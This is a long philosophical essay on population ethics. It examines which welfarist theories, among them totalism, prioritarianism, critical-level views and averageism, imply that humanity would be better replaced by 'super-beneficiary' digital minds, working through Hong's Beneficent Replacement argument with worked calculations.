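# Which welfare-based theories of population value imply that humans should be replaced by beings that produce welfare more efficiently

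## The question and the terms it needs

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. One of its questions, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, is whether creating additional happy creatures can make the world a better place. The question becomes harder when those creatures would live on the resources that now sustain humans. Suppose that some other kind of being, such as a conscious computer program, could turn those resources into far more welfare than humans can. A theory that ranks populations by welfare alone may then rank a world without humans above a world with them, though it isn't obvious which theories do.

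Robert Nozick posed an early form of the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains more happiness from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. The version of utilitarianism on which we should maximise total happiness apparently implies that humans should give the monster everything they have. Nozick thought this counted heavily against the theory.

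Derek Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, found Nozick's objection weak in its original form. For one creature to outweigh all of mankind, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as an ordinary one. Nobody can imagine such a life, and Parfit held that an unimaginable case cannot test a moral principle. But he proposed another monster, an enormous population whose members have only muzak and potatoes. They never suffer, but they have little happiness and their lives are barely worth living. If there are enough of them, their total happiness exceeds that of any smaller, flourishing population, just as the most milk might be in a heap of bottles that each hold one drop. This case replaces the extreme quality of Nozick's single life with a large number of lives, which is not difficult to imagine.

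Parfit did not believe that anyone could face this choice in practice, because much of what it takes to sustain a person goes toward making that person's life worth living at all, and resources spent reaching that point add nothing to total welfare. But he regarded this as a merely technical obstacle, and the plausibility of a moral view cannot depend on what is technically possible. Someone whose view implies that the painless destruction of all life would be the best outcome cannot defend it by pointing out that nobody can bring this about. The obstacle also comes from the needs of human beings, so minds that run on cheap hardware might hardly face it. Such minds might take either Nozick's form or Parfit's.

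### Welfare, its zero point and its unit

An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. "Better" and "worse" here describe states of the world, a sense Parfit distinguishes from the one that applies to agents and their acts. An outcome is worse in this sense if more people suffer or die young, whether or not anyone did wrong. What anyone ought to do about it is a separate question. An axiology is welfarist if only welfare makes outcomes better or worse, which is how Frank Hong uses the word in *Group prioritarianism* (2024). On a welfarist axiology, the end of human music or languages is a loss only to the extent that it makes somebody's life go worse. Hong grants that other values may exist and that replacing humanity might destroy them, but he leaves them out to ask whether someone who counts only welfare can still object to the replacement.

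Welfare may consist of pleasure, the satisfaction of preferences, or goods such as knowledge and friendship. Hong stays neutral between these accounts, but the choice affects which beings have any welfare at all. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen sketched how a system with no conscious experience might have welfare. If a life goes well when its owner's desires are satisfied, and if desires do not require consciousness, then such a system could fare well or badly. He treats whether desires require consciousness as an open question.

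A welfare level measures how good a whole life is for the one who lives it. Parfit's reason for considering whole lives is that a theory that looked only at the average welfare of those alive at a given moment would imply that things would have been better if everyone except the best-off had died. Considering whole lives also means that "replacement" here refers to one population existing over the course of history instead of another, and not to killing humans to make room for machines.

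A life at zero on the welfare scale is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Parfit describes two kinds of life just above zero. One has ecstasies that make its agonies barely worth enduring, and the other is painless and drab. The position of zero matters because adding a life above it raises a population's total welfare, while adding a life below it lowers the total.

Putting humans and digital minds on one scale requires a common zero and a common unit, and preferences alone supply neither. In the standard construction, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, a utility function *u* represents an agent's choices exactly as well as *au* + *b* does, for any positive *a*. So the choices of a human and a program do not determine how many of the program's units equal one of the human's. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss rules that set this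 ratio by giving every agent's preferences equal influence. Such rules mostly exclude beings with superhumanly strong preferences by construction. They may also give a digital thermostat as much weight as a psychologically complex mind, which seems unacceptable.

Sebo and Fischer (2023), in *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*, think that welfare comparisons between carbon-based and silicon-based beings will be difficult, because the two lack the commonalities that help with comparisons within one kind, but that careful researchers might manage some of them. The essay *Increasingly vague interpersonal welfare comparisons* takes a middle position that seems about right. If comparisons within one life make sense, then two identical brains can be compared exactly, and the bounds on a reasonable exchange rate widen as the minds grow less alike, perhaps until no bounds remain. On this view, "100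 times a human's welfare" stands for a range, and a conclusion based on it is secure only if it holds across that range.

### Efficient beings

"Efficient" can mean that a being has a lot of welfare in its own life, or that it produces a lot of welfare for the resources it uses. Let *w* be the welfare in one being's life and *c* the resources needed to sustain it, with both equal to 1 for a human. The first sense corresponds to *w* and the second to *w*/*c*. A gigantic mind with *w* = 100 that uses as many resources as 1,000 humans has *w*/*c* = 0.1, so it has more welfare than a human but produces less per unit of resources. The reverse is true of a tiny mind with *w* = 0.01 that uses a thousandth of a human's resources, which gives it *w*/*c* = 10.

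Shulman and Bostrom coined "super-beneficiary" as a less pejorative name for the utility monster, and they define it as a being "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". Hong's super-beneficiaries both need fewer resources than humans and have more welfare. Ten of them live on what one human needs, and each has 100 times the human's welfare, so *w*/*c* is 1,000. It helps to keep the term for beings like these and to call the tiny mind a small efficient being, because some theories treat the two very differently.

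Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes by which digital minds might come to outdo humans:

- reproductive capacity (software copies itself exactly and fast)
- cost of living (hardware may become cheaper to run than a body)
- subjective speed
- hedonic skew (more of life spent in the pleasant part of the human range)
- hedonic range (pleasures that no human brain can have)
- inexpensive preferences (a wish, say, that at least fourteen stars exist)
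- preference strength
- objective goods and flourishing (deeper friendships, greater achievements)
- mind scale (whichever size of mind gives most welfare for its cost)

Subjective speed is the easiest of these to quantify. Computer clocks run millions of times faster than neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom expect that a digital mind with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than a human. It might then experience thousands of years in one calendar year. They take experienced time to be the right measure of how much welfare a longer life contains. At low speeds, however, cost rises roughly in proportion to speed. A mind that runs twice as fast needs about twice the hardware, and the same money could instead run two minds at the original speed, which together would live as many subjective years. Speed therefore raises *w* a good deal more clearly than it raises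 *w*/*c*. It lets a digital mind spend great wealth on itself without the steeply falling returns that a human would meet.

The most efficient producers of welfare could be much smaller or much larger than humans, depending on how welfare scales with the size of a mind. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, the greatest total comes from vast numbers of tiny minds, and insects may already exceed humanity in their combined capacity for welfare. If welfare grows faster than those resources, the greatest total comes from a few giant minds. Human-sized minds would be optimal only if the relationship changed sharply at about our size, which Shulman and Bostrom consider an unlikely coincidence, except perhaps on accounts that tie well-being to human nature.

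They conclude that the routes together make super-beneficiaries quite likely once technology matures. Some routes matter only on some accounts of welfare (preference strength doesn't matter to a hedonist), but others, such as a low cost of living, matter on almost all of them. All nine routes assume that digital minds have welfare, and they all fail if that assumption is false.

### Whether faster experience is more welfare

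The inference from faster thought to greater welfare is disputed. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), names Shulman and Bostrom among those who rely on it, and argues that a pain that merely feels longer is no worse if its intensity and clock duration stay the same. He asks what "feeling longer" could mean. One possibility is that time seems to slow when a person's thoughts race ahead of outside events, as people report from car accidents. But the speed of someone's thoughts does not seem in itself to make a pain better or worse. Another is that experience comes in discrete frames, like film, and a minute feels longer when it contains more of them. But counting frames gives the wrong result for a mind whose consciousness is continuous. If an unbroken stretch counts as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for such a mind than one second.

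Mogensen finds one model on which a faster frame rate would matter. Suppose that experience flickers, with each percept lasting *x* milliseconds and followed by an unconscious gap of *y* milliseconds. Packing the percepts more densely fills the gaps with pain, which is surely worse, but it can multiply the badness by at most 1 + *y*/*x*. For a millionfold increase, conscious percepts would have to occupy only about a millionth of ordinary waking life. Clock time is still what matters on this model.

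Many people nevertheless find the opposite view obvious when they think about recordings. In Mogensen's example, a computer replays the complete neural activity of a woman, Simone, after her death, once in under an hour and once over decades. Every run feels the same from the inside, so it seems that each should contain the same felt welfare. Mogensen denies this. A reader of *Welfare and Felt Duration* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, replied with a case that needs less theory about computation, in which two identical brains undergo the same physical events, one at twice the speed. It is hard to believe that the faster brain gets half the welfare. So far, though, defenders of this view rely mostly on intuition. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, an essay on the same site that shares their view, objects that the usual defence (happiness is subjective, so time should be too)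 never explains what subjective time is and seems to have no bearing outside hedonism.

Mogensen says he has no proof that a better account of felt duration is impossible. If he is right, one of the nine routes becomes much weaker. Hong's argument does not need that route, because Hong's super-beneficiaries may get their welfare from states that humans cannot reach.

### What experts expected in 2025

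*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people conducted in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Participants assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. They then estimated what share of all digital minds' welfare, ten years later, would come from minds with more than 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The most common answer was 0%. The median was 7.5% and the mean 23.1%, which suggests that a minority gave much higher estimates. Sceptics cited technical barriers and the lack of a commercial motive, and some doubted that "1,000 times a human's capacity" means anything. Others pointed out that even a few such minds could account for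 most of the total welfare.

These figures are weaker evidence against Hong's scenario than they look. His super-beneficiaries have 100 times a human's welfare and would fall below the survey's threshold. Ten years is also a short time in which to reach the technological maturity that Shulman and Bostrom have in mind. The survey offers no evidence about small efficient beings, since Caviola and Saad told participants to ignore minds with much less capacity than a human. They also warn of a bias in the other direction, because their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. Capacity for welfare includes capacity for misery, and a fifth of those who answered a separate question expected the welfare of digital minds to be negative on balance.

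The argument assumes that super-beneficiaries exist. Hong treats whether AI systems can have any well-being as an open empirical question, and he sets that uncertainty aside to see what follows without it. Derek Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical. His projections reach hundreds of millions by the early 2030s, but they count systems with outward traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, and do not measure how much welfare those systems have, if any.

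### The running example and three questions about it

Hong's illustration starts with a world whose resources sustain 100 humans at welfare 1 each. The same resources could sustain 1,000 super-beneficiaries at welfare 100 each. One can add a third case, in which the resources one human needs sustain 1,000 small, efficient beings at welfare 0.01 each.

| World | Individuals | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
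|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Super-beneficiaries | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Small efficient beings | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The super-beneficiaries have higher total and average welfare than the humans. The small efficient beings also have higher total welfare, but their average is much lower.

The super-beneficiaries' total would match the humans' only if their welfare had been overestimated by a factor of 1,000, while a factor of ten would be enough for the small efficient beings. The small beings' total is even more sensitive to a mistake about where zero welfare lies. If the true zero is 0.02 higher than assumed, the humans' total falls from 100 to 98 and the super-beneficiaries' from 100,000 to 99,980, but the small beings' total falls from 1,000 to minus 1,000, because each of their lives is now below zero. The averages all fall by 0.02 and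 keep their order.

This example raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the world of 1,000 super-beneficiaries is better than the world of 100 humans. The second is whether replacing one human with ten super-beneficiaries always makes a population better, regardless of who else is in it. Hong calls the claim that it does Beneficent Replacement. The third is whether the best population that the resources could sustain contains no humans. The possible populations are all mixtures of *h* humans, *s* super-beneficiaries and *e* small efficient beings for which *h* + *s*/10 + *e*/1,000 is at most 100.

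If each replacement is an improvement, the other answers follow, provided that whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. A hundred replacements turn the human world into the super-beneficiary world, so the super-beneficiary world is better. No population that includes a human can be the best, because one more replacement would improve it. The converse does not hold. Suppose a theory scores the human world at 10, the super-beneficiary world at 50, and a world of one human and 990 super-beneficiaries at 52. On this theory, the super-beneficiary world is much better than the human world, but replacing the last human makes things worse.

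## Replacing humans one at a time: total, prioritarian and critical-level views

Hong sets out an argument, with only two premises, that the world would be better if super-beneficiaries replaced humanity. He does not want this to happen, and he sets out the argument to find a premise that a welfarist could reject.

The first is Beneficent Replacement, which covers every population that contains a happy human. It therefore has to hold for replacing the last human among 990 super-beneficiaries as well as the first of 100 humans. It also sets the newcomers' welfare in proportion to that of the human they replace, so ten beings at welfare 100 replace a human at 1, and ten at 50 replace a human at 0.5.

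The second premise is that betterness is transitive, so a chain of improvements always ends in a better world than the one it started from.

Let world *n* be the population after *n* replacements, with 100 − *n* humans and 10*n* super-beneficiaries. World 0 is the human world of the running example, and world 100 is the super-beneficiary world. Beneficent Replacement implies that each world is better than the one before it, so by transitivity world 100 is better than all the others. The argument has only a hundred steps, all the same size, and none is imperceptible, unlike the steps that make some slippery-slope arguments suspect.

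Hong concludes that a world of super-beneficiaries alone is better than any mix of them with humans. Strictly, the argument covers only the mixes in the sequence. Beneficent Replacement does not compare 1,000 super-beneficiaries with 600 of them, or with an empty world. It implies that the best world the resources allow has no humans, but not how many super-beneficiaries it has. This omission makes no difference for most theories, but it does for some critical-level views.

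### What it takes to reject the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) treats the transitivity of "better than" as a standard assumption, and the theories in this section imply it. Each of them gives every population a score and counts the population with the higher score as better. Since "higher than" is transitive among numbers, "better than" is transitive too. Even rejecting transitivity would leave the claim that replacing the last human improves world 99.

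An axiology must therefore deny Beneficent Replacement to escape the conclusion, but denying it may not be enough. The principle is about all populations, so a single exception makes it false, even one that doesn't block the conclusion. Suppose a theory scores world 0 at 10, world 1 at 9, and each later world higher than the one before, up to 50 for world 100. The first replacement makes things worse, so Beneficent Replacement is false on this theory, but world 100 is still the best.

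A replacement that fails to improve the world might make it worse, or the two worlds might be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If they are incomparable, there is no case on grounds of value for or against replacement. Hong wants a theory on which world 100 is worse than some world that still contains humans, which is a stronger demand than that the principle be false.

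### A test for theories that add up lives

Many theories assign a value to each life and add the values up. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call such theories additive and give them a common form. The value of a population X is

V(X) = Σ *f*(*w*),

where the sum runs over everyone in X and *f*(*w*) is the value that a life at welfare level *w* adds to the world. Theories of this kind differ only in the function *f*.

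If *k* beings at welfare *s* take the place of one human at welfare *h*, the sum loses *f*(*h*) and gains *k* times *f*(*s*). So replacement is an improvement exactly when

*k* · *f*(*s*) > *f*(*h*).

The rest of the population contributes the same amount before and after the replacement, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Tarsney and Thomas call this property separability, which means that one can compare two populations while ignoring whatever part they share.

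All the humans in the running example have the same welfare, so under an additive theory every replacement changes the sum by the same amount. If one replacement is an improvement, all hundred are. An additive theory therefore cannot rank world 1 below world 0 and world 100 above both, as the earlier theory did. The best world in the sequence is one of the two ends, unless all 101 worlds are equally good. Someone who thinks the best world would contain both humans and super-beneficiaries, because each kind adds something, needs a theory that isn't additive.

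In this test, replacement is an improvement whatever the exact shape of *f*, if a happy human life adds some value, so that *f*(1) is positive, and a life with more welfare never adds less. *f*(100) is then at least *f*(1), so ten times *f*(100) is at least ten times *f*(1), which is more than *f*(1). An additive theory can therefore reject replacement only if happy human lives add nothing or make the world worse, or if beyond some point greater welfare makes a life less valuable.

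### Totalism and prioritarianism

Totalism is the simplest case, with *f*(*w*) = *w*. Ten super-beneficiaries add 1,000 and a human adds 1, so each replacement raises the total by 999.

Prioritarians count a benefit for more when it goes to someone worse off. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's definition, the function is strictly increasing and strictly concave, which means that extra welfare always adds value but each further unit adds less than the one before. Hong's example is the square root. On this version a super-beneficiary's life counts for √100 = 10 and a human's for √1 = 1, so ten super-beneficiaries count for 100 against the human's 1. World 100 scores 10,000 and world 0 scores 100. (The square root of a negative number isn't a real number, so this function can only illustrate the view for populations in which nobody's life is worse than neutral.)

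Priority for the worse off helps humans, who are far worse off than super-beneficiaries, when both already exist and compete for a benefit. On the square-root version, raising a human from 1 to 2 adds about 0.41, and a super-beneficiary at 100 would have to gain about 8.5 units to add as much. But priority does little for humans in replacement, which compares whole lives. The first unit of welfare in a super-beneficiary's life counts exactly as much as the one unit in the human's life, and each of the other 99 adds value, though less than the one before. This is why Hong finds that creating a super-beneficiary with a good life will always outweigh creating a human with even the best human life.

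The same distinction limits a well-known diagnosis of Nozick's case. *Num Nums* (2021), a blog post announcing the paper *Negative Utility Monsters*, contrasts Nozick's monster with one whose well-being is immensely negative. Relieving the second monster plausibly should outweigh smaller harms or benefits to other people. The post suggests that ordinary prioritarian intuitions may explain why the two monsters seem so different to us, since benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. This explains well why Nozick's monster shouldn't take food from people who need it more, but it can't explain an objection to replacement, because nobody transfers anything and a prioritarian sum rises at every step.

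A prioritarian sum can even favour replacement in cases where totalism opposes it. Suppose that someone has overestimated the newcomers' welfare, and it is really 0.05 each. Ten of them have a total of 0.5, which is less than the human's 1, so totalism favours the human. The square roots of their welfare levels add up to about 2.2, so the prioritarian view still favours the ten. Square-root prioritarianism therefore shrinks the margin in favour of replacement but makes the verdict more robust to this kind of error. Overturning it takes an overestimate by a factor of more than 10,000, compared with 1,000 on totalism.

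A prioritarian could instead decline to apply the theory here. Parfit held at one point that prioritarianism "cannot be applied" when different people would exist in the different outcomes, and that such cases call for other principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Otsuka and Segall have criticised this restriction. It also notes that writers on prioritarianism generally take the relevant population to be all human persons, and calls this premise problematic because it excludes animals. On either restriction, prioritarianism no longer implies that super-beneficiaries should replace humans, but it doesn't imply that they shouldn't. The answer then depends on which principle is used instead, and if that principle is additive, the same test applies to it.

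### Caps, thresholds and upper limits

A more drastic response, which Hong considers but calls ad hoc, is to give no value to welfare above the highest human level. It is a useful limiting case because it removes any advantage super-beneficiaries get from superhuman welfare. If the human maximum is 1, a super-beneficiary with a welfare of 100 counts for 1, the same as a human at that maximum. Replacing one such human with ten super-beneficiaries is still an improvement, because there are more of them and total value rises from 1 to 10.

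Sufficientarians hold, roughly, that what matters most is that people have enough. A draft of Hong's argument, posted on LessWrong under the initials FSH, lists sufficientarianism among the views that give no reason to think a world without humans would be worse. The published article lists critical-level utilitarianism instead. The draft doesn't work through the sufficientarian case, and the answer depends on the version of sufficientarianism.

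The simplest sufficientarian view counts the people who have enough. If humans at welfare 1 have enough, each replacement swaps one person who has enough for ten. If the threshold is higher, say 50, only the super-beneficiaries have enough, which makes the case for replacement stronger. Humans and super-beneficiaries tie only if the threshold is above 100, because then none of them has enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a more refined version with two scores. The first is the sum of everyone's welfare after capping each person's welfare at the threshold and applying a concave function to it. The second, used only to break ties, is the sum of everyone's welfare after raising anyone below the threshold up to it. The entry states this ranking for fixed populations. If we also apply it to replacement, and a life at the human level has a positive value in the first score, ten super-beneficiaries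 have a higher first score than one human, so the second score is not used.

A sufficientarian might object that this ranks a world higher for having more people, when the concern should be that nobody falls short. On that view, we should minimise the total shortfall, where each person with welfare *w* below a threshold *T* has a shortfall of *T* − *w*. With *T* = 1, nobody in either world falls short, so replacement is neutral on this measure, and any secondary concern for welfare above the threshold favours the super-beneficiaries. With *T* = 50, the human falls short by 49 and the ten super-beneficiaries do not fall short at all. Replacement increases the total shortfall only if *T* is above 111, a number that comes up again with critical levels.

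A prioritarian can also hold that a life's value approaches an upper limit as its welfare rises, without ever reaching it. Stroppa's *The Monstrous Conclusion* defends such a theory, called Asymptotic Prioritarianism. Stroppa rejects the claim that, for any population, there is a better one consisting of a single individual. Totalism implies this claim, since one being with welfare above 100 outweighs all 100 humans in the running example. Square-root prioritarianism implies it too, although the single being then needs welfare above 10,000.

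This changes if *f* has an upper limit. For example, *f*(*w*) = *w*/(1 + *w*) rises towards 1 but never reaches it. A human at welfare 1 counts for 0.5, so two such humans count for 1, which is more than any single being can count for. A world containing only one monster therefore can't be better than the world of 100 humans, or even a world of two.

Hong's super-beneficiaries outweigh the human despite the limit because they are numerous. Each counts for about 0.99, so ten count for 9.9 against the human's 0.5. The limit matters only when fewer beings replace more. On this function, replacing two or more humans with one being is never an improvement, however much welfare that being has. If the most efficient minds were few and gigantic, each using the resources of thousands of people, Asymptotic Prioritarianism would therefore favour the humans, but totalism would not.

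This protection commits the view to what Stroppa calls the Absolute Priority Condition. For any benefit to any individual, there is some level of welfare so high that no benefit to a being at that level, however large, matters as much. On the function above, raising one human from 1 to 1.1 adds about 0.024. A super-beneficiary at 100 is already within 0.01 of the limit, so the human's small gain matters more than any improvement in the super-beneficiary's life. Stroppa admits that this is counterintuitive, but argues that anyone who rejects the single monster must accept something close to it. The argument starts with a population that no monster can beat, and supposes that its members are instead so badly off that some monster does beat it. Their lives then improve in small steps back to their original level, and at each step the monster becomes enormously better off. Since the monster beats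 the population at the start but not at the end, at some step a small human gain must count for at least as much as an arbitrarily large gain to the monster.

He also points out that most prioritarians have accepted something nearly as extreme. If priority to the worse off is substantial at every level of welfare, then however many times larger one benefit is than another, there are two welfare levels at which the smaller benefit to the worse-off person matters more than the larger benefit to the better-off person. This seems right, and it makes the limit less of an additional problem than it first appears. But the limit protects only against single utility monsters and small groups of them.

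To favour humans under totalism, someone would have to give a human life more than 1,000 times the weight, relative to a super-beneficiary's, that its welfare alone would give it. The figure is 100 for the square root and 10 for the cap. One might defend such weights by claiming that humans have a higher moral status. Shulman and Bostrom treat moral status separately from welfare, distinguishing super-beneficiaries from "super-patients", beings whose moral status is higher than a human's. Some philosophers deny that anything could have more than the full moral status of a human. The argument doesn't need super-patients, because every figure given so far requires only equal status. Blocking it would require giving digital minds a much lower status than ours, and a theory that did so would no longer value populations by their welfare levels alone.

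### Bending the total instead of each life

If applying a curve to each life's welfare doesn't prevent humans from being replaced, one might apply it to total welfare instead, on the grounds that extra welfare adds little value to a world that already has an enormous amount. For example, a world's value could be the square root of its total welfare. World 0 has a total of 100 and would score 10, while world 100 has a total of 100,000 and would score about 316. World 100 would then be about 32 times as valuable as world 0, rather than 1,000 times.

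The ranking, however, is exactly that of totalism. In Tarsney and Thomas's framework, one population is better than another when its score is higher, so only the order of the scores matters. A strictly increasing function, such as the square root or the logarithm, always gives the larger total the higher score. Applying one to the total therefore can't make a mixed world best or prevent the replacement of even a single human.

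Applying a concave function to total welfare can make a difference when the outcome is uncertain and we rank gambles by their expected score. Suppose we must choose between the human world for certain and a gamble that yields the super-beneficiary world with probability *p* and an empty world otherwise. With plain totals, the gamble is better if *p* is above 0.1%. With the square root of the total, *p* must exceed about 3.2%, and with the logarithm of 1 plus the total, about 40%. Such a function therefore gives a reason for caution only when the replacement is uncertain. Hong's own theory applies a concave function to each group's total separately and then adds the results, which changes the ranking even when the outcomes are certain.

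### Critical levels

On the theories discussed so far, a happy human life always adds value. On critical-level views, it does so only if its welfare exceeds a fixed level *c*. Each life contributes its welfare minus *c*, so a population's value is its total welfare minus *c* times the number of people in it. Defenders usually place *c* above zero, partly to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than any given population of very good ones.

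Replacing a human at 1 with ten super-beneficiaries at 100 is an improvement when

10(100 − *c*) > 1 − *c*.

Multiplying out gives 1,000 − 10*c* > 1 − *c*, so 999 > 9*c*, and *c* must be below 111. Each replacement adds 999 units of welfare and nine extra lives, and each extra life subtracts *c* from that gain.

Oddly, replacement remains an improvement until *c* reaches 111, even though a super-beneficiary has welfare 100 and so its life makes the world worse once *c* is above 100. This is because human lives make the world much worse still. The table shows what happens on either side of these points.

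| Critical level *c* | One human | Ten super-beneficiaries | 100 humans | 1,000 super-beneficiaries | Best of these two worlds and an empty one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (totalism) | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | Super-beneficiaries |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 995 | 50 | 99,500 | Super-beneficiaries |
| 50 | −49 | 500 | −4,900 | 50,000 | Super-beneficiaries |
| 105 | −104 | −50 | −10,400 | −5,000 | Empty world |
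| 120 | −119 | −200 | −11,900 | −20,000 | Empty world |

At *c* = 105, Beneficent Replacement holds for the humans in the example, and world 100 is the best in Hong's sequence. But 600 super-beneficiaries would be better than 1,000, and an empty world would be better still. (Tarsney and Thomas leave empty worlds out of their comparisons because some theories, such as averageism, can't be used to evaluate them. The critical-level formula gives an empty world a value of zero.) At *c* = 120, the humans come out ahead of the super-beneficiaries, but only because there are fewer humans and each life in either group lowers the value of its world.

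Hong says that critical-level utilitarians would accept Beneficent Replacement unless the critical level is far above the welfare of the best super-beneficiaries, in which case they should advocate extinction. In this example, "far above" means more than 11% above. But the empty world is already the best of the three once *c* passes 100, so the human world is not the best at any critical level. Replacement is better than the human world but worse than the empty one over a range of critical levels that depends on how many beings replace each human. If *k* beings at welfare *s* replace a human at *h*, the range runs from *s* to *s* + (*s* − *h*)/(*k* − 1). With two super-beneficiaries per human, it would run from 100 to 199. With just one, *c* cancels out and replacement is always an improvement.

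A critical level this high would be hard to defend on other grounds, because any level above 1 implies that the happy humans in the example make the world worse by existing. If they make it better, *c* must be below 1, so a human contributes less than 1 and ten super-beneficiaries contribute more than 990. Critical-range views replace the single level with a range of welfare levels that don't count in a population's favour, but as Stroppa notes, this changes only what lives near the neutral level contribute.

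Combining a critical level with priority for the worse off doesn't help either. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia applies the concave function to both a person's welfare and the critical level, then subtracts the second result from the first. If that function is the square root, replacement is an improvement when 10(10 − √*c*) > 1 − √*c*, that is, when *c* is below 121, which makes the odd band wider.

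Taken literally, though, Beneficent Replacement is false on every critical-level view with *c* above zero, because it covers humans at any happy level and gives their replacements 100 times as much welfare. For a human at welfare *h*, the condition becomes *c* < 111*h*, so replacement makes things worse if *h* is below *c*/111. With *c* = 0.5, this affects only humans whose welfare is below about 0.0045. Such lives are barely happy, and the exception doesn't cover the 100 humans in the example. But this is another case in which the principle is false on a theory that still ranks the super-beneficiary world above the human one.

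Much more depends on what counts as one life. Thornley (2024), in *Critical-set views, biographical identity, and the long term*, observes that theories that subtract a constant from each life's welfare score are sensitive to whether two lives are really the same life. For digital minds, this could be hard to settle. Suppose that a super-beneficiary loses all its memories every time it restarts. We might count it as a single life with welfare 100, or as a series of short lives whose welfare adds up to 100. Totalism assigns it a value of 100 either way. On a critical-level view with *c* = 0.5, its value is 99.5 if it is one life, and each additional life lowers that value by 0.5. If each super-beneficiary amounts to 200 lives or more, replacing a human with ten of them makes the world worse.

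On a prioritarian sum, by contrast, dividing a life into many raises its total value. On the square-root version, one life at 100 counts for 10, but 100 lives at 1 count for 100. Thornley thinks that questions of biographical identity are a reason to reject critical-set views and accept the total view. Anyone who agrees must give up the only way in which a modest critical level might have favoured humans over super-beneficiaries.

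## Average and variable-value views

Greaves's *Population axiology* defines averageism as the view that one state of affairs is better than another exactly when its average well-being is higher. A new life's effect on the average depends on how well off everyone else is, so averageism is not additive and the test for additive theories does not apply to it. Averageism could in principle favour the first replacement in Hong's sequence and oppose the last.

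In fact it favours all hundred. Each replacement adds 999 units of welfare and nine individuals, so after *k* replacements the average is

(100 + 999*k*) / (100 + 9*k*).

The average rises from 1 to about 10.1 after the first replacement, 91 after fifty, 99.9 after ninety-nine and 100 after the last.

The average keeps rising because each replacement adds 999 units of welfare and 9 individuals, or 111 units per added individual. This raises the average as long as it is below 111, and it always is, because humans have 1 unit each and super-beneficiaries have 100. The same threshold applies to critical-level views because averageism in effect uses the population's current average as its critical level.

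### High welfare at any cost

Under averageism, the super-beneficiaries' high welfare matters, but not how few resources they need. A world with one super-beneficiary is as good as a world with a thousand, because average welfare is 100 in both. Suppose that a single mind has a welfare of 2 and needs all the resources that sustain 100 humans. Replacing the humans with this mind would cut total welfare from 100 to 2, but averageism counts this as an improvement because average welfare rises from 1 to 2. Averageism would favor replacing them even with a single being only slightly happier than they are, whereas under Asymptotic Prioritarianism no single being could outweigh them, however happy it was.

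*The Sum of Averages* (Grill 2023) calls this kind of objection "Minimalism". *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (Sider 1991) gives an example from Parfit. Adam and Eve, alone in the world with a welfare of 100 each, could create a hundred people with a welfare of 99 each. Averageism implies that this would make the world worse, because it would lower average welfare to about 99.

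Averageism implies that the world would be better without the last human, even if her life is happy and she uses no resources. Suppose that 1,000 super-beneficiaries use all the available resources, and that one human at welfare 1 could live alongside them without using any. Her existence would lower average welfare from 100 to 99.9. Averageism therefore violates what Greaves calls the Mere Addition Principle, according to which adding people with lives worth living, while leaving everyone else as they were, never makes things worse.

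Averageism can even prefer adding one terrible life to adding two good ones. Adding two happy humans to the 1,000 super-beneficiaries lowers the average to 99.80, while adding one being with a welfare level of minus 90 lowers it only to 99.81. Greaves calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. The problem is especially bad in a world of super-beneficiaries, because the happier the rest of the population is, the less difference it makes whether a newcomer's welfare is slightly above zero or far below it.

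### Where Beneficent Replacement fails

Hong takes averageism to imply Beneficent Replacement, on the grounds that each replacement raises both total and average welfare. Average welfare does rise in his sequence, but not in every population that the principle covers. In a population of 99 beings at welfare 1,000 and one human at 1, the average is about 990. If ten super-beneficiaries at 100 replace the human, the average falls to about 917. The newcomers are much better off than the human was, but they lower the average because there are ten of them and each is far worse off than the other 99 beings.

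The principle does hold for every mixture of humans at 1 and super-beneficiaries at 100, which is enough for Hong's argument. But it can fail again if the humans differ in welfare. For example, if the last human among 990 super-beneficiaries has a welfare of only 0.5, her ten replacements have 50 each, and the average falls from 99.9 to 99.5.

These exceptions offer very little support for keeping humans. In both cases, the average would be highest if the human were absent and not replaced (1,000 in the first population and 100 in the second). Under averageism, the replacement is bad because the ten newcomers would lower the average more than she does, and keeping her has no value.

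### Variable-value views

Averageism is least plausible when hardly anyone exists. Adding a hundred happy people would seem well worth doing if only Adam and Eve existed, and perhaps less so if many billions did. *Value and population size* (Hurka, 1983) sets out principles on which an increase in population has more value when the population is small. Sider reports that Hurka supported them with an analogy to endangered species, since we go to great lengths to save the last few members of a species simply because they are few. In *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, Ng (1989) discusses a view of this kind, which maximises "number-dampened total utility", but adopts the total principle for impartial comparisons.

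In its simplest form, the value of a population X with *n* members is

V(X) = average welfare × *g*(*n*),

where *g* rises with *n*, but ever more slowly, towards an upper limit. If *g*(*n*) were simply *n*, V would be total welfare. Once *g* is close to its limit it hardly changes, so only the average can make much difference.

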